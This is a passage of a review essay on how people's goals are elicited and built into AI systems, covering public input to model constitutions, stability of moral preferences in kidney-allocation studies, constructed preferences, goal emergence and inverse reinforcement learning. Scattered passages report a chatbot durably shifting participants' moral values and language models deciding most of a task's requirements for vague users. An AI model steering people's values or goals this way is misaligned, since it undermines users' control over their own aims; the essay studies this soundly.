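Raters also compared how harmless the models were, and the difference was just large enough to be statistically significant. But the paper labels the score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is unclear which model raters judged less harmful.

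The comparison shows that changing the constitution changed the model, but not that only the public could have supplied the new principles. The public contributed a principle about disability that Anthropic's staff hadn't written, though they might have if someone had suggested it. Anthropic's model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, reports that the company added a principle on disability rights from this research to Claude's actual constitution, a small but definite change to the product.

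*Chain of Alignment* (2024) has the public set the objectives and experts write the detailed rules for meeting them, so people don't have to guess how a principle will work in practice. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge model answers and had compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It changed some passages as a result and left others alone. This counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, because the company decided which answers to act on. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new and much longer constitution, which its own staff wrote with comments from outside experts.

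### Planning inside a company

Many of the people who could raise a problem early are designers or product managers at the company, but they can't follow the engineers' plans. In *AI LEGO*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a web tool to help them. An engineer describes the planned system in eight blocks that cover its life cycle, including problem formulation, task definition, data, model, training, testing and feedback.

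Colleagues then review each block using a question, such as whether the problem is ethical to take on. They can also ask a language model to play people the system might affect and describe those people's concerns.

Eighteen practitioners tested AI LEGO in six teams, each with an engineer, a product manager and a designer. The engineers planned systems based on real AI incidents, with the names removed, and the other two reviewed the plans separately. Every reviewer tried three set-ups, in an order that varied between teams. They found an average of 1.9 problems per plan with Google Docs and an existing worksheet for thinking about harms, 3.7 with the blocks and questions, and 5.6 with the simulated stakeholders as well. Two of the researchers, who didn't know which set-up had produced which problem, judged the problems found with AI LEGO more likely to occur but no more severe.

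The tool did well in the comparison, but no system changed because nobody built one, and nobody asked the people such a system would affect. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that simulated stakeholders are unlikely to reveal blind spots that come from lived experience, and some participants worried about relying on them. A simulated dialysis patient might well mention long waits, but is less likely to mention that the clinic's phone line closes before her shift ends. The tool seems most useful for preparing a team to talk to real patients, who would then have a plan they could understand and criticise.

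### From a stated goal to a trained one

Once people have stated a goal, somebody still has to build it into the system. In the real kidney ranking this is fairly simple, because a programmer can write the agreed weight into the rules and anyone can check it. The food charity's models were almost as easy to inspect, since each had only a few weights and its owner could test it on new cases.

A language model has no such list of weights to read. The public's principles reached Huang and colleagues' model only through a series of steps, and each could lose something:

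1. Researchers reworded what people had written.
2. A language model interpreted the principle when it compared two answers.
3. A reward model learned from those comparisons.
4. Training adjusted the chatbot to score well on a particular set of prompts.
5. Users then asked it about other things.

This project was weak at the fourth step. Huang and colleagues trained both models on harmlessness with the same prompts, and they acknowledge that prompts chosen to suit the public's principles might have worked better. If few prompts involve disability, a principle about disability has little chance to affect training. They also left the model to settle conflicts between principles, though these conflicts are the part of a goal tree that people most need to discuss.

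They also could not measure directly whether the model followed its constitution, so the lower bias scores are encouraging but indirect evidence. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows a specific principle. It also cites earlier research in which a few general principles made a model fairly harmless, while specific ones gave finer control over its behaviour. That suggests keeping the detail in what people say instead of reducing it to a general principle such as "be fair".

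Huang and colleagues also quoted some of the public's principles that Anthropic's constitution lacked to both models. The public model tended to agree with them, while the standard model's answers tended to include disagreement. This is also weak evidence, because a model can agree with a quoted principle but not follow it in a conversation where nobody mentions it.

A company therefore has to test whether its model follows a goal in situations unlike those used in training, because a model can do well on familiar prompts without having learned a goal that appears in its constitution. The people who asked for the goal could help choose those situations.

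It would also help to record people's reasons for their preferences, which votes and choices between pairs leave out. If developers knew why a kidney patient cares about waiting time, they might be able to work out what the tool should do in a case that no vote covered.

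## Do people's goals hold still long enough to be built in?

The 431 people who helped set the weights for the kidney score compared the priorities once. A developer who trains a tool on answers like theirs assumes they would give much the same answers next week. If they wouldn't, it matters whether they had changed their minds or were never sure, because the tool will keep applying their first answers either way.

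### Asking about the same patients again

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested how steady such answers are by asking people which of two imaginary patients should have priority for a single kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each session. Eight attributes described each patient, including the years of life they would gain, their time on the waiting list, their dependent children and any violent crimes. The researchers invited people to five sessions, with up to three days between them, and 404 people completed at least three sessions.

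Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the attributes so that people would be less likely to recognise the repeats. Two of the six were meant to be easy. In one, patient A would gain 15 years of life and patient B only 10, but the other seven attributes all favoured B. In the two hardest pairs, four attributes favoured one patient and four favoured the other. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

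*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, found a similar pattern in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of its two experiments, which recruited 82 people, participants gave their usual answer about 99% of the time on pairs of patients where nearly everyone agreed. For example, almost all of them favoured a patient who would gain 20 years of life and had waited five years over one who would gain five and had waited three. On three pairs that divided people, participants gave their usual answer 86 to 88% of the time. Most changes of answer were therefore in the close calls, so a developer could build in the easy judgements with some confidence.

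### Measuring how much people change

Keswani and colleagues use two measures. One, **response stability**, is the share of times a person gave their usual answer to a repeated pair. Someone who saw a pair ten times and chose patient A eight times has a response stability of 0.8. The lowest possible score is 0.5, but a person who tossed a coin every time would average about 0.62 over ten showings, because one side usually comes up more often by chance. A score of 0.8 is therefore only about halfway between guessing and perfect consistency.

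**Model stability** concerns how a person decides, and it uses all 60 answers. For each session, the researchers fitted a formula that weighs the eight attributes to predict that person's choices. They then applied the formulas from two sessions to 10,000 new pairs, counted how often they picked the same patient, and allowed for luck:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

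Suppose a participant's formula weights a year of waiting the same as a year of life gained on Monday, but one and a half times as much on Thursday. The two formulas pick the same patient in 80% of the new pairs, whereas unrelated formulas would agree on 50%. Model stability is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Identical formulas would score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

Each person's formulas agreed less as the time between sessions grew, although the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.12). Some of the disagreement comes from the method, because sixty answers are not many for estimating eight weights. Even someone whose weights never changed would get a slightly different formula each time. But that wouldn't explain why the disagreement grew with time.

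The researchers split the participants at the midpoint of each measure, which produced four groups. This method would label about half the participants unstable on each measure even if they were all steady, so the patterns in the groups are more informative than the group sizes.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Formula from session to session | People | How they decided over time |
|---|---|---|---|
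| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important attribute |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but started with a more complicated formula |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Weighed many attributes throughout, in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Weighed many attributes and kept changing how much each one counted |

These differences affected how well AI could learn from people. The researchers trained a small neural network for each person on 80% of that person's answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group that was stable on both. With a single language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points, but that model made more errors in every group. When they trained the personal networks on one session and tested them on later ones,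 errors for the least stable group generally increased over time.

A better network could remove only part of this error. If someone gives their usual answer to a pair 80% of the time, a network that has learned that answer perfectly will still be wrong on the other 20%. When a policy averages the views of hundreds of people, many random changes cancel out, so they matter less. Boerstler and colleagues studied only individuals, so their study doesn't show how steady a group's combined judgement is.

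The participants in Keswani's study were also members of the public making imaginary choices with nothing at stake. Doctors might be more consistent, or might agonise more. Even the people who finished all five sessions took only a little over eight days on average, which is too short to show how someone's goals change after a year on dialysis. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research on slower changes, such as people reorganising what they care about as their roles change and they grow older.

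*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people drop out of trials lasting several weeks, and that those who stay may behave differently because they know researchers are recording them. Even in Keswani and colleagues' short study, only about a third of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed three sessions, and those who did may have been more patient or consistent than the rest.

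### A change of mind or a slip?

Suppose two people each see the same pair of patients ten times, twice in each of five sessions.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | A, A | A, A | A, A | B, B | B, B |
| Second person | A, B | A, A | B, A | A, B | A, B |

Both people chose A six times, so both have a response stability of 0.6. A Bradley–Terry model would also give the same result for both, with patient A about 0.4 points ahead. But the first person seems to have changed their mind after the third session, while the second seems unable to decide. The order of the answers therefore helps distinguish a change of mind from indecision. Repeats within a session are especially useful because sessions took about 22 minutes, and few people reconsider their principles and then change back in that time.

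A neat switch doesn't prove careful thought either. Two of Keswani's groups came to rely more on a single attribute. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favour the later ones. The people who kept weighing many attributes are just as hard to interpret, because they may not have formed a view yet or may have wanted to treat each case on its merits. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone can't separate these explanations. A system would need to know which explanation is right to decide which answers to follow.

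Asking people for their reasons would help, but only partly. Keswani and colleagues asked everyone who finished the fifth session to rate the attributes and describe their strategy. Participants whose choices depended on very few attributes still tended to say that several had influenced them.

After each choice in their second experiment, Boerstler and colleagues showed participants a message naming the patient about to get the kidney and offered them a chance to go back. Participants went back less than 2% of the time on the repeated pairs, including the difficult ones. Misclicks therefore probably explain few of the changed answers, although people may click through a message that appears 60 times a session.

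Researchers could learn more by showing people two of their own conflicting answers and asking which one they stand by, and why. They could also test the fatigue explanation by giving some participants much shorter sessions. If those participants didn't simplify their decisions, fatigue would be the likelier cause.

Waiting to see whether a change in people's goals lasts doesn't settle whether they thought it through. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot argued for more lenient views of conduct that participants had judged immoral. Their average rating fell from 7.49 to 7.10 immediately afterwards, on a scale with a midpoint of 5, and was 6.97 at a follow-up up to two weeks later. Noise would not produce a lasting shift in one direction. But a developer who treated every lasting change as a considered one would include this shift,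 even though the experiment doesn't show that participants had thought the matter through.

### Making up an answer on the spot

Beyond the question of whether preferences change, psychologists have long suggested that people often have no ready-made preference to report and put one together when asked. Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference.

The classic evidence is an experiment that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets like this one:

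- **The safe bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- **The long shot:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

On average, the two bets pay almost the same, about $3.95. Participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask at least as much for it as for the long shot. But 127 of the 173 participants put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. A common explanation is that choosing draws attention to the odds, while naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize.

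Noise can't easily explain why so many people reversed in the same direction. It is also hard to say which answer is the real preference, because each was a reasonable response to a slightly different question. For the kidney tool, asking patients to choose between two people might therefore produce a different ranking from asking them to score each person out of ten, even on the same afternoon.

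The problem affects the training of language models too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether raters' answers are preferences at all before working out how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of answer:

- A **non-attitude** is an answer from someone with no opinion, given because the task demands one.
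- A **constructed preference** reflects real considerations, but different ones come to mind on different occasions.
- A **measurement artefact** comes from the question, as when one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting.
- A **genuine preference** stays much the same over time and under different wordings, fits the person's related views and predicts what they do.

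Developers could tell many of these apart by repeating some questions in a later session, rewording others and changing the order of the options. Consistency checks would not detect disagreement among raters about what "helpful" means, since each rater may answer consistently.

In existing datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points out of 100. Dropping any group of raters would reverse some close verdicts, so inconsistency may not explain all of this change. Many of Keswani's least consistent participants were weighing the most attributes, so a developer who removed them would be left mostly with people who had a simple rule.

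Wording seems to matter less in some settings than the bets suggest. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) changed the question people were asked so that their answers would better fit a chosen mathematical model of preference. In one experiment, the fit improved only slightly, and possibly by chance. The same change had an unintended effect: it significantly shifted answers towards a different model.

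Some preferences may still exist before anyone asks about them. According to the research that Kanwal and Tran review, making a choice changes what people prefer mostly when their preference was weak or uncertain to begin with. That fits the kidney experiments, in which people barely changed their answers on the easy pairs. A patient who wants a transplant that lasts is unlikely to drop that goal because a researcher rewords a question. But the patient may never have had to decide how many years of waiting should outweigh one more year of life.

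### When the standard forms along the way

If people sometimes construct their preferences, an AI system can't find out what they want just by asking better questions. In *The Boundaries of Automation*, Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) base an argument about the future of automation on this idea. They give three separate grounds for keeping people involved in a task.

One reason to involve people is technical. They can do things that AI can't, or they notice different things. A food company's AI might suggest promising recipes, for instance, but somebody has to taste them. This reason weakens as AI improves. Another reason is that people may need or value taking part. A doctor who is accountable for a treatment should review it, and a student learns by working through a proof. This reason lasts as long as people care about things like accountability and learning, however good the AI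 is.

The third ground is target emergence, in which the standard of success becomes definite only as a person works with drafts or options. Fourati and colleagues describe someone who asks an AI for a picture of a modern coffee shop. Asking for a brighter picture changes only the picture, and asking for several rough versions first changes only the method. But if the person sees a few versions and realises that they want a warm, quiet neighbourhood café, the earlier pictures no longer meet the standard, even if they were excellent depictions of a modern coffee shop.

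Fourati and colleagues think this reason would remain however capable AI became, because it comes from the task, not from a weakness in the system. A faster and more skilful AI could draw a thousand coffee shops in a second, but there would be no finished standard for it to meet at the start.

They put the idea in simple notation. In ordinary optimisation, a system produces one draft after another and judges them all by the same goal, *G*₀. With target emergence, the goal can change at each round:

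*G*ₜ₊₁ = Φ(*H*ₜ),

where *H*ₜ is everything that has happened up to round *t*, including the drafts and the person's reactions to them, and Φ is whatever process turns that history into the next goal. The formula makes no prediction, since Φ could be anything. It just says that the starting goal may not be enough to work out the later ones.

The goal can emerge to different degrees. It is "revealed" if the person had it all along but couldn't put it into words, "refined" if a vague aim becomes specific, and "constituted" if the standard itself changes. These three cases can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a committee asks for a ranking of patients waiting for kidneys that keeps waits fair, sees a draft that puts rural patients near the bottom, and decides that distance from a hospital should count. Its members may always have cared about rural patients, worked out what they meant by "fair",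 or adopted a new goal. Observers, and even the members themselves, might not know which.

For many tasks, people don't need to explore drafts to learn what they want. Users of a unit converter already know, and even a designer may settle on a standard early and leave the rest to a machine.

### Could a good predictor skip the drafts?

An AI that knew you well enough might predict that you would want the neighbourhood café and draw it first. AI systems can already make useful guesses about what people are trying to do. In *Just-In-Time Objectives* (2025), a language model inferred people's objectives from screenshots of their work. Across 410 examples from 205 participants, the inferred objective was rated accurate and useful in the great majority of cases.

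People already had those goals. In *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) explain why a person's next goal is harder to infer. Evidence such as documents and messages shows what the person has done, while a goal concerns something they have yet to bring about.

Fourati and colleagues accept that better prediction would reduce the need for discussion when a person has a stable goal but struggles to express it. Their case against a perfect predictor concerns the other kinds of goals, and its three parts are not equally strong.

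The first argument is that small uncertainties add up. Suppose a goal can take two forms and has a 5% chance of switching at each round, for reasons nobody can foresee. The best possible predictor is then right about any one round 95% of the time, but its chance of being right 100 rounds in a row is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

However, a predictor only needs to identify the goal a person ends up with, not every step, and people often reach the same goal by different routes. In this example the endpoint is no easier to predict than the steps. After 100 rounds the prediction is barely better than a coin toss, because the goal keeps switching at random and never settles. A longer conversation wouldn't reveal a settled goal either. The arithmetic shows that a simple system can be unpredictable, but it describes something closer to noise than to a person discovering what they want.

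The second part is that some people may never settle on a goal, so there is no final goal to predict. This is true but limited, because many tasks eventually require a decision. The OPTN must at some point choose a set of weights for allocating kidneys, even if its committee could keep refining them for years.

The third part is more persuasive. Even if the prediction is right that someone would eventually choose the neighbourhood café, they may reject it when it is offered straight away, because they haven't seen the alternatives that would have made it appealing. There is some evidence that ownership matters in this way. In a study that Molinaro and colleagues cite, people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on goals written by an AI, even though the AI's goals were equally relevant and better formulated.

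A very capable AI could respond by explaining why the café is the better choice, and the person might agree at once. Fourati and colleagues reply that the explanation would then serve the same purpose as the drafts. The joint process would still happen, but it would be compressed into "a single persuasive exchange".

This reply makes the claim easier to defend but much weaker. If reading one convincing paragraph counts as taking part in forming a goal, people will always take part, but they might do very little while the AI does nearly all the steering. Target emergence gives a reason why a person has to come to accept the standard, but it doesn't specify how much of the thinking they must do or how many options they should see first. Fourati and colleagues partly address this gap by distinguishing influence, which they consider unavoidable, from manipulation, which undermines a person's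 ability to notice, question or redirect what is happening. Researchers can test whether people are able to notice.

### Changing course with a language model

In *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development*, Wittig, Mailach and colleagues (2026) followed computer science students through a four-month project to build a web application. Before each conversation with GPT-4, a student had to state an intention, such as generating code, fixing a bug or asking about the programming language. Two of the researchers later read 135 of the conversations and found that every message fit the stated intention in only 52 (38.5%).

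Not all of the other 83 conversations involved a change of mind. In 35, the first message already didn't match the label the student had picked, so the student had probably picked the wrong one or wasn't sure what to ask for. In the remaining 48, the mismatch came later, usually soon after the model's first answer. Even then, the student's goal may not have changed. For example, a student who asks for some code and then asks what it means wants a different kind of help but may still have the same goal.

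When people do develop their goals in conversation, they may add to them more often than they reverse them. *DiscoverLLM* (2026), which presents a method for training models to help users work out what they want, checked 75 conversations from its user study. The users of the trained model who appeared to change their minds were, on closer reading, browsing directions the model had offered, trying one before asking for another.

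People also recognise things they left out when a model suggests them. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026), 26 people compared their own statements of what a piece of software should do with a language model's rewrites. In 43% of the 130 comparisons, they said the rewrite correctly added something they hadn't mentioned. As with the MBA students and their master list, some of these additions may have been new wishes rather than forgotten ones.

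In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) tried to trace where each part of a goal came from. They treated a goal as an outcome, such as a plan for a day in Manhattan, plus a set of requirements, such as a rest stop after lunch. They then had language models judge whether each requirement in 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning came from the user, the AI assistant or both.

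Users mostly shaped the goals themselves. The models' share ranged from 11 to 26%, depending on the kind of task, and they rarely affected the overall aim. They contributed more to the details, and as conversations about data analysis went on, they began to introduce more requirements than the users did. Models also influenced some of the requirements that users added. The researchers sorted a small sample of these, and 60% followed something the model had produced, such as a draft that made the user want a change. That is roughly what target emergence would look like, although a draft can also remind people of something they wanted all along.

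The users often hadn't realised how the work was divided. Kim and colleagues had ten people plan a trip with a language model and then showed each of them an analysis of their conversation. Nine said it helped them notice things they had missed. One participant agreed with the result but said they "didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Participants lowered their rating of their contribution to carrying out the task by an average of 1.8 points on a five-point scale.

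Participants also changed their views of who had shaped the goals, some giving the model more credit and others less. Their ratings of the model's influence changed by 1.6 points on average, and the overall average fell slightly, so some people had been giving the model too much credit. Ten frequent AI users planning holidays are weak evidence for any general claim, and they may have adjusted their ratings to match the scores on the screen. Still, if people are this unsure about a trip they planned minutes earlier, asking them isn't enough to establish whether a goal was theirs.

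Models decide more of a task's requirements when users give less direction. Kim and colleagues simulated conversations with a second language model playing the user. When the simulated user gave only vague directions, the assistant's share of the requirements rose from 31% to 70%. Real users may behave differently, but the result is a concern for anyone who hopes that goals will emerge in use, because the model would decide most for people who start without a settled goal. The extra requirements didn't improve the work either, since the number of requirements had almost no relationship with the quality of the result across the simulations.

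A user who does notice and changes direction may find that the model doesn't keep up. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) turned standard test tasks, which normally state everything at the start, into conversations in which the user revealed, revised or redirected the request along the way. Models from several families did substantially worse on these conversations than on the original tasks. A developer who relies on people to settle their goals during use therefore needs models to follow changing requests, which current models do badly.

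It is unclear how often these conversations change what people want rather than help them say it. Fourati and colleagues suggest looking at whether people who start with similar aims reach different ones after seeing different drafts. A researcher could give two groups the same brief for a kidney ranking, show one group drafts that favour patients who have waited a long time and the other drafts that favour patients who would gain more years of life, and then ask both groups to write down what a good ranking should do. If each group ended up favouring whatever it had seen first, choosing the opening draft would be a decision about the goal, and someone would have to be accountable for that decision.

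## How can a system model the way a person sees the problem?

A surgeon who keeps turning down kidneys from older donors may care more than other surgeons about how long a transplant lasts, or she may expect younger kidneys to come along sooner than they do. Her refusals look the same either way. A helpful system would stop sending her these offers if her goal explains the refusals, but if a mistaken belief explains them, it would show her how long her patients are likely to wait.

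Any method that infers people's goals from their actions has to assume something about how they see the problem. The simplest methods assume that they see it correctly.

### Working backwards from an action

Bayesian goal inference starts with a list of goals a person might have and a probability for each. When the person acts, the system multiplies each probability by the chance that someone with that goal would have acted that way:

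P(goal | action) ∝ P(goal) × P(action | goal).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results until they add up to 1.

The hard part is knowing how someone with a given goal would act. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) describes a widely used assumption that people are roughly rational, meaning that they are more likely to take an action the faster it gets them to their goal. A number called β sets how rational they are. When β is zero they act at random, and as it rises they come closer to always taking the best action. For a choice between two actions, the model is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with β times each action's value in place of its score.

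Suppose a nurse can walk home from a clinic by a short route over a footbridge or a long one through a park. Goal A is to get home quickly and goal B is to spend time in the park, and the system starts with even odds. If she knows the bridge is open, she takes the long route with probability 0.1 under goal A and 0.9 under goal B. She takes it, so the probability of goal B becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

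But she may wrongly believe that the bridge is closed. In that case she would probably go through the park whichever goal she had, say with probability 0.9, so seeing her walk that way would leave the odds between the goals even.

If the system doesn't know what she believes, it can infer her goal and her belief together:

P(goal, belief | action) ∝ P(goal) × P(belief) × P(action | goal, belief).

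With a 50% chance that she has the mistaken belief, there are four equally likely combinations before she sets off.

| Her goal | She thinks the bridge is | Before the walk | Chance of the long route | After the walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: get home quickly | open | 25% | 0.1 | 4% |
| A: get home quickly | closed | 25% | 0.9 | 32% |
| B: enjoy the park | open | 25% | 0.9 | 32% |
| B: enjoy the park | closed | 25% | 0.9 | 32% |

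Goal B now has a probability of about 0.64, well short of 0.9. From her walk, the system can almost rule out one combination, that she is in a hurry and knows the bridge is open, but it can't tell the other three apart. Watching her for another month wouldn't help much, because if her belief stays the same, the probability of goal B will level off at two thirds.

Telling her that the bridge is open would help far more. If she then switches to the short route, the probability of goal A rises to about 0.83. If she keeps walking through the park, the probability of goal B rises to about 0.94.

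### How good are the guesses?

A system that models people as acting sensibly can infer the wrong goal when their plans fail. For example, someone who wants a treasure might use their only key on the nearest door and then be unable to open the next one, which has the treasure behind it. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) allows for such failures by modelling a person who plans a limited way ahead, acts, and then plans again. Its algorithm infers the person's partial plan as well as their goal.

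They tested the algorithm on ten paths through a maze of doors, keys and coloured gems, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful. Eight people watched a figure follow the paths and judged which gem it was after. The algorithm's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the people's average judgements, compared with 0.51 for an older method that treats mistakes as random slips. The older method went wrong when the figure turned back to fetch a second key, because it treated undoing an earlier move as a fairly likely slip.

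Onlookers can be wrong about a person's goal, so agreeing with them doesn't show that the algorithm is right. In a more direct test, five people produced 30 paths each. Three quarters of the way along, the algorithm's first guess at the goal was correct 79% of the time in the maze, which had three possible gems, and 73% of the time in a word-building game with five possible words. Both results are well above chance, but the algorithm had a complete list of the possible goals, and people's goals outside these games don't come from such a short list.

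*Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) found that as tasks became more complex, standard Bayesian inference became worse at predicting human observers' guesses about others' intentions. A version that accounted for an observer bias related to how predictable a plan is did not have this problem.

The largest real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which works out a reward function from behaviour, is in recommending routes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how Google Maps applied IRL to 110 million trips. The resulting model weighs factors such as traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. With so many trips, one driver's odd belief hardly affects the model, but a belief that many drivers share can. If most people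 avoid a street because they wrongly think it is dangerous, their trips will look like a preference for other streets.

### Where belief and goal look the same

A system can predict the nurse's next walk without representing why she goes through the park, but the reason matters when something changes. Rawat and Rust give an example from Denmark, which had taxed new cars heavily for so long that past sales gave little evidence of what a lower tax would do. Researchers estimated what car owners wanted and simulated their choices under other tax rates. If they had mistaken a belief for a preference, their model could have fitted past sales perfectly and still made wrong predictions once people learned the truth.

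*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) infers people's preferences, beliefs and biases together from their behaviour, allowing for false beliefs and changeable priorities. It found that a few actions often fail to identify a single set of preferences, although its model could still capture the range of explanations that people themselves offer. A system could therefore show a surgeon two or three possible explanations for her refusals and let her choose.

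Watching people in new situations can remove some of the ambiguity. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that a learner that picks the right situations can learn as much about a person's reward function as behaviour can reveal, sometimes from only a few situations. The proof assumes that the person always acts optimally.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption, and the result no longer holds. They prove that however much of a person's behaviour is observed, more than one combination of what the person wants and how they go about getting it can explain it. Someone who walks through the park every day might love parks and choose well, or hate parks and reliably choose badly. The second explanation fits every walk as well as the first, however absurd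 it sounds, and telling the person about the bridge wouldn't refute it. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some wrong explanations are about as simple as the right one and would lead a system to seriously harm the person's interests.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs assumptions about how people's behaviour relates to what they want, and that it can't learn these from observation alone. Most of us make such assumptions without noticing. In the route example, we assumed that the nurse would usually pick a route that suited her goal, given what she believed. A developer has to write assumptions like this into the system, and could reasonably ask the people it serves whether they are true.

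These assumptions don't have to be perfect. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly which errors several common models of behaviour tolerate. It also says that eliminating all the ambiguity and error is unrealistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

**Comparisons between examples** have the same problem, which matters for RLHF. When people compare pairs of short clips from chess games, they tend to prefer clips in which their side captures the queen, because they expect that to lead to a win. A system might conclude that capturing queens is the goal.

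Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose giving each clip a score with two parts:

score = reward during the clip + *V*(final position).

*V* is how well the person expects things to go from the final position, and it can be wrong. Fitting both the reward and *V* lets the system attribute the value of a captured queen to *V* and keep winning as the reward. This can work because two clips that end in the same position have the same *V*, so a preference between them can only come from what happened during the clips. Comparing clips with different endings then reveals *V*.

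Marklund and Van Roy prove that this method recovers the right reward function even when the person's beliefs are wrong, and their computer experiments support this result. The theorem assumes that a reward function can express the person's goals and that the person judges every clip by imagining the future in one consistent way. The previous section gave reasons to doubt that people are so consistent. Still, these assumptions are much less demanding than requiring people's beliefs to be correct.

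Listing the beliefs a person might hold is also a lot of work. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula for inferring goals and beliefs together, but simplifies it by assuming that the person knows the environment perfectly. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) allows for uncertain beliefs by dividing probability into a few equal portions and distributing them among the possible situations. With three portions, four situations give 20 possible beliefs, and ten situations give 220. The system must consider each belief with every possible goal. This is manageable when the person is unsure which of several boxes holds a key, but not when the beliefs include everything a patient might think about transplants.

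### When the person is trying to teach

So far the person has been going about their business while a system watches. People who want help usually do more than that, and they explain, point and demonstrate. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model this as a game between a person and a robot:

1. The person knows the reward function. The robot has only a probability for each reward function the person might have.
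2. On each turn, both of them see the current situation and act.
3. Both receive the same reward, which is whatever the person's reward function gives.
4. The robot updates its probabilities according to what the person did.

The person has a reason to teach the robot, because both do worse when it doesn't know what the person wants. In the paper's example, a person makes two office supplies, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person loses 0.02 on the first turn but gains 4.1 on the second.

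Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid, with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. In an efficient demonstration, the person went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. In a teaching demonstration, the person visited the other good spots too, and the robot did better afterwards on every measure. Teaching worked best when the robot's model of the person allowed for some mistakes. If the model assumes random behaviour, the robot learns nothing from a demonstration, and if it assumes perfect behaviour, the robot can't distinguish between the many goals that would produce the same perfect path.

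The game assumes that the person knows exactly what they want, never changes their mind, and sees the situation as accurately as the robot does. The best strategies also require the person and the robot to coordinate in advance, which the paper concedes is infeasible in reality. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve the game and relaxed its assumption that people are rational, but their method still relies on the person having full information. Neither version can represent the nurse who is wrong about the bridge or a patient who is still working out what matters most.

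### What a request takes for granted

Suppose patients ask the imagined kidney tool to give priority to whoever has waited longest. They count the wait from the start of dialysis, but the tool counts it from the day a hospital added the patient to the list. The tool could follow their request and still rank patients in an order they didn't want.

*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) treats this kind of mismatch as a basic cause of misalignment. People choose their words according to what they think the system can do and how they expect it to do the task. Mechergui and Sreedharan define a stated goal as misaligned if the system could achieve it without achieving the person's true goal.

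Their example is a household robot that someone asks for a cup of tea. The quickest way is to use the stale leaves at the bottom of the cupboard. The person also offers a plan, which is to fetch the ladder, climb up, take the good leaves and make the tea. The robot can't climb ladders, so it can't follow the plan, but the plan still contains information about what the person wants. The robot uses it like this:

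1. It simulates the plan in the person's model of the task, in which robots can climb. The result is a list of everything the person expects to be true at the end, such as that there is tea, that it contains good leaves and that the robot used the ladder. The true goal must be somewhere on this list.
2. If the robot can make everything on the list true by some other route, it does so and asks nothing.
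3. Otherwise it asks about one item at a time, for example whether the person would mind if it didn't use the ladder. It starts with the items whose answers it estimates to be most useful.
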